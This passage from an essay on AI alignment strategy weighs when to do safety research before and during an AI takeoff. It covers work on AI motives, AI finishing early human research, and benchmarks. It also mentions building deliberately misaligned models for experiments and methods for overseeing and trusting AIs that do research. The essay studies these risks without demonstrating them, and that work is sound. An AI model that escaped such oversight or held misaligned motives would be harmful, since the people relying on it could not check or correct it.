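Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence to come from a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, rather than from language models. He thinks the drives behind kindness and aggression depend mainly on other parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers could therefore study how to give such an AI good motives before they work out how it learns. He urged Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind who studies the learning algorithm, to work on motives first. If researchers work out the learning algorithm first, somebody will be able to build a powerful system before anyone knows how to make it care about people.

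It is probably too late to make this choice for the route that leading companies now follow. They have all built their businesses on large neural networks, and anyone who argues that another route would be safer would have to persuade them despite that investment. Smaller choices remain open, such as whether to adopt network designs that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Byrnes's argument would also fully apply again if language models stopped improving and companies had to look for a successor. Acting on it would still require cooperation, because one researcher who changes direction doesn't prevent others from continuing.

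### Early work that AI could finish

Most of the arguments for waiting assume that people will do the later research. If AI does most of it, research that people can't finish in time may still be useful. Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that people could ask future AIs to continue even a very incomplete line of research. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. He had in mind theoretical work that people alone would need decades to make practical.

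Readers disagreed about how much this preserves the value of long-term research. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI will continue a line of research only if somebody directs it to, so early researchers need to convince the leaders of AI companies. Another reader answered that outside researchers could use publicly available models, though companies might keep most of the chips. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed theory could send the AI in the wrong direction.

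Anthropic's August study offers some evidence on both sides. Its agents mainly refined published human techniques, but they scored no better when given a human idea to start from. The study only used problems with a clear score, so it doesn't directly test Nesov's argument, which is about problems that nobody can yet score.

The value of early human work also depends on how it combines with the AI's. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* distinguishes two possibilities. If the contributions add up, and AI will do 1,000 units of research, ten units of early human work increase the total by 1 percent. But if AI's useful output is limited by how well people can direct and judge it, early work that makes people 10 percent better at this increases the whole output by 10 percent. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can check easily from research they can't, which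 suggests that each model may be right for a different kind of research. Human understanding adds little when a score shows whether a method works, and much more when people have to judge an argument.

One reply to that essay lists three kinds of work to do before AI takes over most research:

- methods for overseeing AI researchers, so that people can use them safely
- conceptual and policy work, which AI will probably be slow to speed up
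- problems that a few years of human effort could turn into problems AI can speed up

In interpretability, for example, AI may be poor at deciding what counts as a good explanation of a network's behaviour, but once people have defined that precisely, AI could search for explanations that meet the definition.

Benchmarks do something similar for practical research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capability research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering than on new insights. It recommends preparing benchmarks, deliberately misaligned models for experiments, and research proposals in advance. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a model the paper calls highly uncertain, but the recommendation is consistent with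 the August study, whose agents needed several good benchmarks for each fault. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* says that AI can already take over many routine safety tasks, so people can begin automating those while they prepare for systems that can do research.

By contrast, researchers can often postpone large experiments on current models and software that AI will soon write easily. They should still do some of this work now, because they need experience with real models to develop good concepts and tests, and because their forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do may be wrong.

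### If the takeoff has already begun

If the takeoff is already under way, as some people think, it is too late to add to the head start, and every further month without research shortens the usable window. If nobody in the invented example does any alignment work during the first year of the takeoff, the probability of finishing in time falls from 0.48 to 0.28. The drop is this large only because the example includes cases in which the work would have finished exactly on time, but it shows how much a short delay can reduce the chance of success when the margin is small.

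The question of when to start then applies to each piece of research separately. Some people would save their main effort for a sprint near the end, when they can study the most capable systems that people still control. One supporter also worried about misjudging the moment and starting too late. A sprint must also leave time to use its results. One alignment researcher estimated that companies would need about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the field's best idea at any given time. If so, only ideas that existed at the start of an 18-month takeoff could affect the outcome. Anthropic's recent repairs took a few months, so 18 months is probably too long for a small change in training, but it may be realistic for a method that requires building models differently.

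Developers could make up for part of the missing head start by pausing early in the takeoff, as in Gan's plan of learning first. Without a pause, the work that will take longest to become useful most needs to start immediately. This includes theoretical research with many dependent steps, agreements that other developers must accept, and methods for deciding whether to trust AIs that do research, since their help is of little use without those methods.

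People who think the takeoff is still a few years away would prioritise much the same work as people who think it has already begun. They would disagree more about recruitment and training. A programme that turns students into alignment researchers in four years is a sensible investment if the takeoff starts in five. If the takeoff began last year and will be over in two, the money would be better spent on researchers who can start work this month.
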